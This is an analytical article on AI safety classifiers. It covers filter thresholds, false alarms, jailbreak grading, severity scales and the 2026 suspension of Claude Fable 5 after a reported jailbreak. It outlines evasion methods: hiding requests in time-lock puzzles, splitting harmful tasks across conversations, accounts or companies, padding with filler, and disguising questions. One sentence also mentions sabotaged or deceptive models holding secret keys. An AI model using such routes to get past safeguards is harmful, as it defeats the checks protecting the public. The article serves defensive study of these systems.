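A time-lock puzzle is quick to set but takes a fixed amount of time to solve, even with many processors. To set one, choose two secret prime numbers, multiply them to get n, and ask for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

which is the remainder after dividing r^(2ᵗ) by n. For a toy example, take the primes 7 and 11, so that n = 77, with r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder each time, and gets 16. No step can begin before the previous one ends. The setter knows the primes and can take a shortcut. The exponent, 2¹⁰ or 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With enormous primes and a large t, cryptographers believe that the solver has no shortcut.

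In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides it in a prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The first assumption is realistic for most deployed filters, because few developers would pay for a filter as expensive as the model. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as capable as the model could replace the model, and would then need its own safeguards. But the assumption excludes Anthropic's probes, because they read the model's internal state.

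The fourth assumption is much further from practice. The theorem shows that an unprotectable model could exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that their model's behaviour may be contrived. But they reply that flaws which once looked contrived have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. This is a reasonable warning against relying on prompt filters alone, but it isn't evidence that any commercial model would obey such a prompt.

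Two further theorems cover much more powerful prompt filters, but they assume the model holds a secret key that lets it read the attacker's messages. That might describe a sabotaged model or one that was deceiving its developer, but not an ordinary jailbreak.

If a model decodes a concealed request and then answers in plain language, an output filter can still read the answer. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It assumes that harm is hard to recognise. In the proof, an answer counts as harmful because it conceals a puzzle that no filter can solve in a reasonable time.

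That could be a fair model of one of Ball and colleagues' examples, a cost-cutting plan that subtly steers a business away from certain kinds of client, but it fits poorly with instructions for making a weapon, which an expert could recognise. They themselves say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents a new mathematical argument as showing that filtered systems "can never be completely safe". That may well be true, but the theorems of Ball and colleagues don't prove it for any particular system in use, or indicate how much work it would take to find a hole in one.

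### Giving the filter more to read

Many of these gaps exist because the filter checks too little text, and a developer can narrow them by giving it more context. An exchange classifier evaluates the prompt together with the response, and a filter for agents can also check earlier messages in the conversation.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how much it helps a filter to read the whole conversation. They used Google's Gemma 4 to simulate conversations in which an agent carried out 582 harmful tasks, each already split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless tasks. Another copy of Gemma 4 acted as the filter, with a threshold that flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations. It caught 78% of the harmful tasks when it read only the agent's current message, and 93% to 96% when it could read the whole conversation up to that point.

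The 78% is surprisingly high, given that guard models labelled nearly all the pieces in the office tasks harmless. One likely reason is that Gemma was reading the agent's actions, and in many of these conversations the agent did something plainly harmful well before the final step.

The filters were much worse at timing. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Filters that read the whole conversation flagged within this window in 17% to 50% of the split tasks, and most of their mistakes were early flags. An early flag prevents the harm, but it often means the filter is reacting to ordinary preparation that an innocent user might also ask for.

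A filter's accuracy also depends on what the developer asks it to judge. When Gemma read the whole conversation and judged the overall intent of the requests, it detected prompt injection no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52. When it judged the agent's actions instead, its AUC rose to 0.985, and it detected split tasks almost as well as before.

A 10% false positive rate would be far too high for a commercial service, although these harmless conversations probably resembled attacks more than everyday traffic does. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Pramod and colleagues say that good performance on their benchmark doesn't show robustness against a deliberate adversary.

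Brown and colleagues studied the harder case where the pieces arrive in separate conversations. Given one prompt at a time, Llama Guard 3 distinguished pieces of harmful biology questions from pieces of permitted ones with an AUC of 0.60. Training on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76. A perfect score may be impossible, because the researchers labelled each piece by the question it came from, and a harmless-looking piece could come from either kind.

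The researchers then had the filter keep up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from a history of up to 400, and a model judged them together. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a much larger general model. The larger model apparently made better use of the extra context.

A simpler version that stored only a user's most recent prompts worked well when about half of them were harmful. An attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless questions to push out the suspicious ones. Keeping the most suspicious prompts makes this harder, but harmless filler still significantly raised the false-positive rate for every classifier tested.

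This kind of memory fails if the attacker spreads the pieces over several accounts, which is why Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the agents' conversations between instructions. An attacker can also send the pieces to models from different companies, so no single company has a record of the whole task.

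## Thresholds, base rates and false alarms

A developer worried about these gaps could lower the classifier's threshold to block anything doubtful, which takes no retraining. But a lower threshold also blocks more harmless requests, and these are so much more common than harmful ones that even a tiny error rate affects many people.

### Moving the threshold

Write s for the score a filter gives an exchange and τ for the threshold. Two rates describe the filter:

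detection rate = P(s > τ | harmful)

false-positive rate = P(s > τ | harmless)

Lowering the threshold τ can only raise the detection and false-alarm rates or leave them unchanged. If τ is low enough, the filter blocks everything and both rates are 100%. The number of false alarms added per extra catch depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges overlap.

The numbers in this example are invented. A service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 of those and flags 0.1% of the rest. If the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges form two bell curves of equal width, these two rates imply that the centers of the curves are about 4.7 standard deviations apart. That distance is enough to calculate what share of each group any other threshold would flag.

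| False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 85 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |

Moving from the first row to the second adds about 900 false alarms for each extra harmful exchange caught, and moving from the second to the third adds more than 20,000. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, but returns diminish like this for any filter whose higher scores reliably mean a higher chance of harm.

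For their 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. These limits included a maximum rise of 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

A better classifier separates the scores of harmful and harmless requests more clearly, so the developer can block more harmful requests without blocking more harmless ones. Better training data can improve this separation even when the new examples are all harmless. When Sharma and colleagues added examples generated from their list of permitted topics, robustness improved by over 40%, probably because the classifier could then distinguish harmless from harmful chemistry and didn't need such a cautious threshold.

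### Why most flags are wrong

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter in the example raises 10,095 flags and 95 of them are correct, which is under 1%. If a better filter halved the false-positive rate to 0.05% and still caught 95, the share would be about 2%. In general,

P(harmful | flagged) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the base rate (the share of all exchanges that are harmful), d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Here π is 1 in 100,000, so the harmless exchanges dominate the sum. Even a filter that caught all 100 harmful exchanges would be right only 1% of the time. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

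Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught all twenty records and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be. Axelsson expected the security officer to learn to ignore such a detector, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness.

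The argument applies less directly to safety classifiers that block automatically, because they keep blocking however many false alarms they raise. It does limit what a developer can do after a block. If 99 out of 100 flagged users are innocent, the developer can't reasonably ban them all, and having staff read 10,000 conversations to find 95 harmful ones is expensive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for networks, where acting on every alarm costs too much and ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. An attacker's first few failures are fairly safe because they look like honest users' false alarms. Many flags on one account are much stronger evidence of an attack, although someone like a virologist could trigger as many through legitimate work.

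The base rate in the example is a guess, and the share of correct flags depends heavily on it. If 1 exchange in 1,000 were harmful, about half the flags would be correct.

A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. Let p be the chance that an exchange is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful one through and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

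p > B/(B + M).

If a needless block costs $1 and a missed harmful exchange costs $10,000 on average, the developer should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model reduces the cost of a needless block, which justifies a lower threshold. But this calculation holds only if a block prevents the harm. A determined attacker can reword the request and try again, losing only a little time, so a block is worth less against them than against someone who gives up.

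### Refusals and computing costs

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds of Anthropic's first prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. A later version covering the same kinds of weapon refused about 1.74%.

The final system from Sharma and colleagues, which covered only chemical weapons, added 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a rise of 0.38 percentage points that they say wasn't statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, which is a large expense for a company when only a few requests need to be stopped.

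The January 2026 system did much better on both refusals and added computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic says it adds about 1% more computation.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. The paper's figure covers every query the system flagged, including any harmful ones, but this probably makes little difference because nearly all flags are likely to be false. The comparison with the original system is more misleading, because Cunningham and colleagues also measured a version of the older design, and its refusal rate was far below 0.38%.

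| System | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| January 2026 system, probe then classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore came from something other than the new architecture, such as different rules or thresholds. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it. Its main improvement was in efficiency. It used about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier, and red-teamers still found it harder to beat.

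### A cheap check before a costly one

The last two systems in the table are cascades, in which only the exchanges that a cheap first check finds suspicious reach a more expensive classifier. If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

In the cascade without a probe, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier's compute per query, c₂, is set to 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, so reducing the second's compute would have saved little. Cunningham and colleagues instead replaced the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic. This lowers the average to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what it was, which matches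 the saving they report.

The cascade accounts for only part of the compute savings. The version without a probe reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the single exchange classifier, but switching to a newer, more efficient classifier would have reduced it by a factor of three even with only one stage.

The probe, which is the first check, raises many false alarms that users never notice. At the January 2026 rates, it would escalate 550,000 of every 10 million exchanges. The second stage would clear about 99% of those, and the system would refuse the remaining 5,000.

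The first check raises the base rate of harmful exchanges for the second stage. If the probe in the earlier example escalates 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges, about 1 in 5,600 exchanges that reach the second stage is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 before. Telling them apart is still hard, since the harmless exchanges that reach this stage are the ones that look most like attacks. But the developer can use a much better classifier here. A classifier that runs on only 5.5% of the traffic can use 18 times as much compute per exchange as one that runs on everything, for the same total compute.

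A cascade is weak because whatever the first check clears never reaches the second. If the first catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 96% of those, the system catches 95%. The first check therefore needs a very low threshold. OpenAI deals with this by making the first check broader. Cunningham and colleagues report that, for biological misuse, it only decides whether the content relates to biology. The topic should be harder to hide than harmful intent, but this approach also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second check.

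### The safety margin

Developers also block some requests they believe are harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin allows for ordinary classifier mistakes and can also protect against some jailbreaks. Suppose truly harmful requests score at least 6 and the developer blocks everything above 5. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 2 can bring a harmful request from 6 down to 4, which gets it through. If the developer blocks everything above 3 instead, the same jailbreak only unblocks requests that would have scored between 3 and 5, which are mostly harmless. Anthropic says every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 was of this minor kind, but that is the company's own judgement. A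 jailbreak that lowers scores far enough will get harmful requests through however wide the margin is.

Anthropic already aims to block the two most dangerous of its four categories of cybersecurity use, so the margin affects the other two, low-risk dual uses and benign uses. It expects to allow many low-risk dual uses, such as research on the dark web, but still blocks a large fraction of them. It doesn't intend to block benign uses, such as debugging, and considers any such blocks likely false positives.

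Cybersecurity needs a wide margin because honest and harmful work overlap so much. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it, so someone who asks why a program crashes on certain inputs could be trying to do either. Defenders even use some prohibited techniques regularly, such as evading security software.

Questions about making weapons are usually easier to separate from honest ones. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons rules mostly concern chemicals on the strictest list of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and very few honest users need help with those. Biology is somewhere in between. Researchers making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and Anthropic notes that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

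The August 2026 biology update shows that a developer can shrink a margin without simply raising the threshold. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and says the retrained classifier flagged far fewer biology requests but still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. Much of the old margin had therefore come from the classifier's inability to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. But Fable 5 still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, where harmless and harmful projects can involve the same work.

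Margins can also grow. In July 2026 Anthropic added a cyber classifier to stop a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. It admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which the company itself categorizes as benign uses.

Some users claim the effect was severe. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, measured a fall in Fable 5's debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9 and blamed transfers to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified this. A transferred task should score about as well as Opus 4.8 does, so a drop that large would mean that Opus 4.8 is very bad at these tasks or that the test counted interrupted tasks as failures.

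Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives a milder account, also unverified. Mercor, which supplies training data and tests to AI companies, found that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on its software benchmark than in June. Nearly all the loss was in diagnosing faults from system records, where the score fell from 70% to 50%. Scores for building software fell by only 2 points, and scores for other professional work barely changed. Fable 5's overall score of 54.8% is still above Opus 4.8's 45.3%, as one would expect if only some tasks were transferred. The pattern fits Anthropic's admission, but neither set of results is good evidence of how often ordinary programmers run into the classifier.

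### Who pays for false alarms

A rise of 0.38 percentage points is one extra refusal in about 260 conversations. Most people would never notice that, but chemists would, because the false alarms are concentrated in their field. In a sample of real users' chemistry questions, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model hadn't refused. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level set. A researcher who asked 20 questions like the GPQA ones in a day would have about five blocked.

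Sharma and colleagues think the classifier raises many false alarms on difficult chemistry questions mainly because it has a limited understanding of the subject. In their tests, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness. If that holds, a developer can reduce false alarms for chemists by spending more on computing. Probes may increase false alarms, since Cunningham and colleagues found that theirs flagged more harmless scientific requests.

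Tests of Fable 5 from June 2026, before the changes to its cyber and biology classifiers, show how an average can hide this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results from the testing company Vals AI. Counting every refusal as a failure lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%.

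The 93% includes answers from Opus 4.8 to the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked. A user with an exam question therefore loses very little when it is transferred, but gets no answer if it is refused outright. Transfers may do more harm on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work with tools, the classifiers transferred about 35% of tasks, some partway through. The transferred tasks succeeded 17.6% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the others, although the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

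False alarms hurt the developer, because frustrated customers can go to a competitor. In cybersecurity, they can also make the public less safe. If a filter stops a hospital's security staff from finding a flaw, attackers using another model can still exploit it.

Developers can reduce false alarms by setting different thresholds for different people. The share of dangerous requests is presumably lower among verified biologists than among everyone who asks about viruses. The same score therefore implies a lower chance of harm when it comes from a verified biologist's request, and the developer can justify a higher threshold. Anthropic says it plans to open Fable 5's biology capabilities to researchers through trusted access of this kind. People who can't prove who they are, such as students and hobbyists, would still face the lower threshold and its false alarms.

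### What the extra blocking buys

Accepting more false alarms can allow a developer to release a model sooner. Anthropic says that by blocking almost all biology at first, it could release Fable 5 for other uses weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise classifier.

A stricter threshold also makes attackers work harder. In the illustrative example, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% cuts the share of harmful exchanges that get through from 5% to 0.8%. If attempts are independent, an attacker then needs about 125 attempts on average to get one through, up from 20. The change also blocks 90,000 more harmless exchanges in every 10 million, whether or not anyone is attacking.

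That calculation assumes that the attacker's prompts score like the harmful ones the developer has already seen. An attacker who disguises a prompt so that it scores like ordinary conversation can get past any threshold that lets ordinary conversation through. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, Protect AI's filter roughly halved an assistant's useful work, but adaptive search still usually beat it.

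## What counts as a successful jailbreak

Researchers who report that somebody beat a filter don't all mean the same thing. Suppose a developer forbids its model to explain how to open a certain make of safe, and a user gets an answer anyway by disguising the request. Depending on the study, the attack counts as a success if:

- the answer breaks the developer's rules, even if it offers only general remarks about locks
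- the answer is correct and detailed enough to follow
- the same disguise gets answers about most makes of safe, which makes it a universal jailbreak
- the user can now open a safe that they couldn't have opened with a library, a search engine or some other model.

A filter might let through rule-breaking answers every day without once giving an attacker a new capability.

The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, measures how much more often a model breaks the rules when it is attacked. If the share of answers that stay within the rules drops from 80% to 60% under attack, the model has a "resilience gap" of 20 percentage points. The gap is the same whether the extra rule-breaking answers are vague or expert.

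This makes sense when the words themselves are harmful, as with abuse aimed at a person. But instructions for a weapon are harmful only if they work, so a tester also has to judge their quality.

### Grading the detail of an answer

Anthropic's red-teaming tests judge answers by rubric grading, which Cunningham and colleagues describe. For each forbidden question, a language model writes a rubric, a list of things that a useful answer would contain. Further calls to a language model check the attacker's answer against the list, and the answer's score is the number of items it satisfies. Write r(a) for the score of answer a, and r(a₀) for the score of the same model with no safeguards. The answer counts as harmful if

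r(a) ≥ ½ r(a₀).

If the rubric for the safe has 20 items and the unguarded model covers 16 of them, an attacker's answer has to cover at least 8.

Comparing the answers with those of an unguarded model avoids crediting the filter for information the model lacks. If a model can supply only 4 of the 20 items, no attack on it can reach a fixed bar of 10, so any filter would look perfect. But with the comparison, the same answer can count as harmful from a weak model and harmless from a strong one, even though it would help a burglar equally in both cases.

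The threshold of half is also arbitrary, and counting items gives them all equal weight. An answer could pass by covering 8 easy items while leaving out the one step that nobody can work out alone, and an answer that includes that step could fail because it covers only 5 items.

Testers also have to decide how many questions a jailbreak must get a model to answer before they call it universal. The 2025 definition from Sharma and colleagues requires a majority of the questions in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and counted any attack that got answers to more than five as a "high-risk vulnerability", then looked separately for attacks that got answers to all eight. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, requires answers to more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026).

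A jailbreak that gets answers to six of eight questions is therefore universal by the 2025 definition but not by FAR.AI's, which requires more than three quarters. The difference matters in practice because only four of the 13 high-risk vulnerabilities that red-teamers found in Anthropic's older design yielded answers to all eight questions.

### Errors by automated graders

Expert graders are too slow and expensive for a study with thousands of answers, so most researchers use software. Early programs checked whether an answer began with a refusal phrase, so they counted a friendly but useless reply as a success. Some researchers reused filters for toxic language, which can miss harmful answers that are politely worded.

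*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six newer graders on the same human-labelled answers. The graders use different definitions of success. JailbreakRadar counts an answer as a success if it is relevant, adds something that wasn't in the prompt, and either provides some of the requested information or expresses willingness to provide it. StrongReject gives refusals a zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the forbidden question into weighted parts and scores the answer on each. If a model was asked how to crack a safe and replied that it would gladly help and that the first step was to find the maker's name, JailbreakRadar might count that as a success and JADES might not.

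Five of the graders use a general language model as the judge, and Mu gave all five the same model so that any differences would come from the grading method. The model had its refusals removed, because a judge that refuses to read harmful text can't grade it. The remaining grader, HarmBench, uses its own classifier.

JADES agreed with the human labels most often, on 92% of a set of 400 answers and 95% of a harder set of 330 that contained no outright refusals. Its designers also created the first set, which might have favoured JADES, but the designers of a competing grader, JailMeter, created the harder one. Both sets are entirely in English. The people who labelled the first set sometimes disagreed, so the human labels aren't perfect.

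JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, judged about 85.5% of the harder set correctly, but only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench counted 85 answers as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real ones. Because these errors partly cancel out, a researcher using it would report a success rate of 26%, fairly close to the true 22%.

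These errors would cancel out much less if real successes were rare, for the same reason that most of a filter's flags are wrong when harmful requests are rare. On the harder set, JailbreakBench correctly classified about 75% of the real successes but also classified about 12% of the failures as successes. Suppose an attack gets 1,000 answers past a filter, but the disguise garbles them so badly that only 10 are useful. With the same error rates, JailbreakBench would report a success rate of about 12% instead of 1%. JADES would report about 5%, and most of the answers it counted as successes would still be failures.

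The calculation applies only to answers that aren't refusals. When a filter blocks a request, almost any grader can tell that the attack failed. Grading errors matter most when an attack gets past the filter and produces an answer that looks helpful.

An error rate measured on ordinary attacks may also be too low for automated ones, which tend to exploit the grader's mistakes.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

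Cunningham and colleagues measured how much disguising questions and answers can reduce a model's accuracy. They gave Claude Opus 4 the GPQA Diamond exam, first normally and then through two attacks that scatter a question across a longer text and have the model disguise its answer. The model could reason before answering in all three conditions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

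GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The more damaging attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the milder one removed about half.

The loss grows when an attacker needs several correct answers. If each answer is independently correct with probability equal to the exam score, the chance of three correct answers in a row is 41% for the undisguised model, 12% under the milder attack and 3% under the other. A real attacker could ask again or check some answers elsewhere, but someone without the expertise to do the work may also struggle to tell which answers are wrong.

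Cunningham and colleagues are worried because the two attacks differed so much in how badly they damaged the model's answers. If the damage depends on the particular disguise, attackers can probably find new disguises that get past the filter and preserve more of the model's ability, so developers couldn't rely on the damage as a further safeguard.

Two attacks on one model are weak evidence of how far that search could go, and a multiple-choice exam is only a rough test of whether a model can give long practical instructions. But an attacker doesn't need the model at full strength, because a very capable model that has lost half its advantage may still be more helpful than the best model the attacker could use freely.

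### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

When the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, the main dispute was whether a jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

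On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

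The government cited national security. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that officials described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the order came after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

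Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and tried the same tasks on other models. It says many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could also write the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, which it blocks as part of its safety margin.

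The company nevertheless trained a new classifier against the technique and says it blocks over 99% of attempts but raises more false alarms. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

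If Anthropic's tests were sound, they are good evidence that the flaws described in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique, which might still work on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the cyber abilities unique to Mythos, but the company is judging its own product. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admits to knowing very little about the specifics.

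The government's alarm is easier to understand given that the filter guarded Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. An official who hears that someone has found a hole in such a model's safeguards has some reason to act before knowing how big the hole is. But the suspension was a very disruptive way to gain time, because it also took the model away from everyone using it for harmless work.

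The figure of over 99% covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not adaptations of it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous when they target high-risk domains.

### A scale for severity

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

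An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores.

| Criterion | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model works at the level of an expert, or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
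| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and records CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it, for example, if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no way to fix the problem soon.

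Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021 in a common piece of logging software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the jailbreak rates CJS-0, because attackers can already find it with any scanner.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero for capability gain, so it would probably rate CJS-0 or not much higher on the scale Anthropic has proposed, even though the incident took Anthropic's own model offline. That is a reason for someone else to do the scoring, but comparing a jailbreak with the attacker's alternatives is sensible whoever suggests it. Techzine describes the proposal as part of a bid by Anthropic to write the rules for the whole industry.

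The comparison also depends on which alternatives the baseline includes, whatever scorer is used. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and an attacker can jailbreak either. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model among the attacker's alternatives, both can report a capability gain of zero, although the attacker has gained a lot from the two models' existence. Assessors would have to agree whether the baseline includes only what other models do without a jailbreak or also what they do after one.

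Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cited as a model. CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and for years US federal agencies used the scores to decide how quickly to fix each flaw. The government's cybersecurity agency has since switched to another method because the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how exposed or important the affected system is.

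The CJS scale leaves out some of the same context. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is a much smaller problem than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and fears that each lab and regulator will end up with its own. It would prefer the work to join existing projects such as OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, of which Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member.

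CNAS had already proposed a different, government-run assessment on 26 June. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and judge it on four criteria. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are compared with what is already available, and how many people can get hold of the technique. The fourth is depth, which is whether the jailbreak works only on a single message or lasts through a long conversation or an agent's extended task. Depth would capture some of the missing context, since an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do more damage than a chatbot that gives one bad answer.

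An older score from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, shows how much the choice of criteria matters. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates

score = 10 × (0.25v + 0.15m + 0.3s + 0.3q),

where v is the share of AI companies affected, m is the share of models affected, s is the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique and q is the average quality of the answers. A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95. The formula has no term for capability gain. A trick that made every model recite forbidden material from a public textbook could score close to 10 and still rate CJS-0.

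By November 2026, the industry had moved towards a common framework. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though the publication couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. The framework has nearly the same four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, and also measures capability gain against existing tools. At the top of that scale, a jailbroken model is about as capable as one with no safeguards, which is the same comparison Anthropic uses in its rubric grading.

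The Forum treats capability gain as the most important criterion and uses it to limit how far the other scores can move the final rating. Simply adding the scores could rank a famous, easy trick that helps attackers only slightly with many tasks (1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10) above a secret, difficult one that removes every safeguard for a single devastating attack (3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3). The Forum also stresses that a zero means ordinary security practices should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless.

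The Forum invited comments on the framework until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime, so it was still a proposal at that stage. The government finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models by early August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *View* suggests that the secrecy hides little, because the science of testing models is still so immature. But outsiders can't check whether officials now use any severity scale, or how they would rate another finding like Amazon's.

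## Red-team results against deployed classifiers

Most public evidence on how hard it is to find jailbreaks for commercial systems comes from Anthropic, which pays outsiders to attack its classifiers, and from UK AISI, which attacks several companies' models with their cooperation. Both have found universal jailbreaks this way, but the effort required has varied enormously.

### The 2025 prototype

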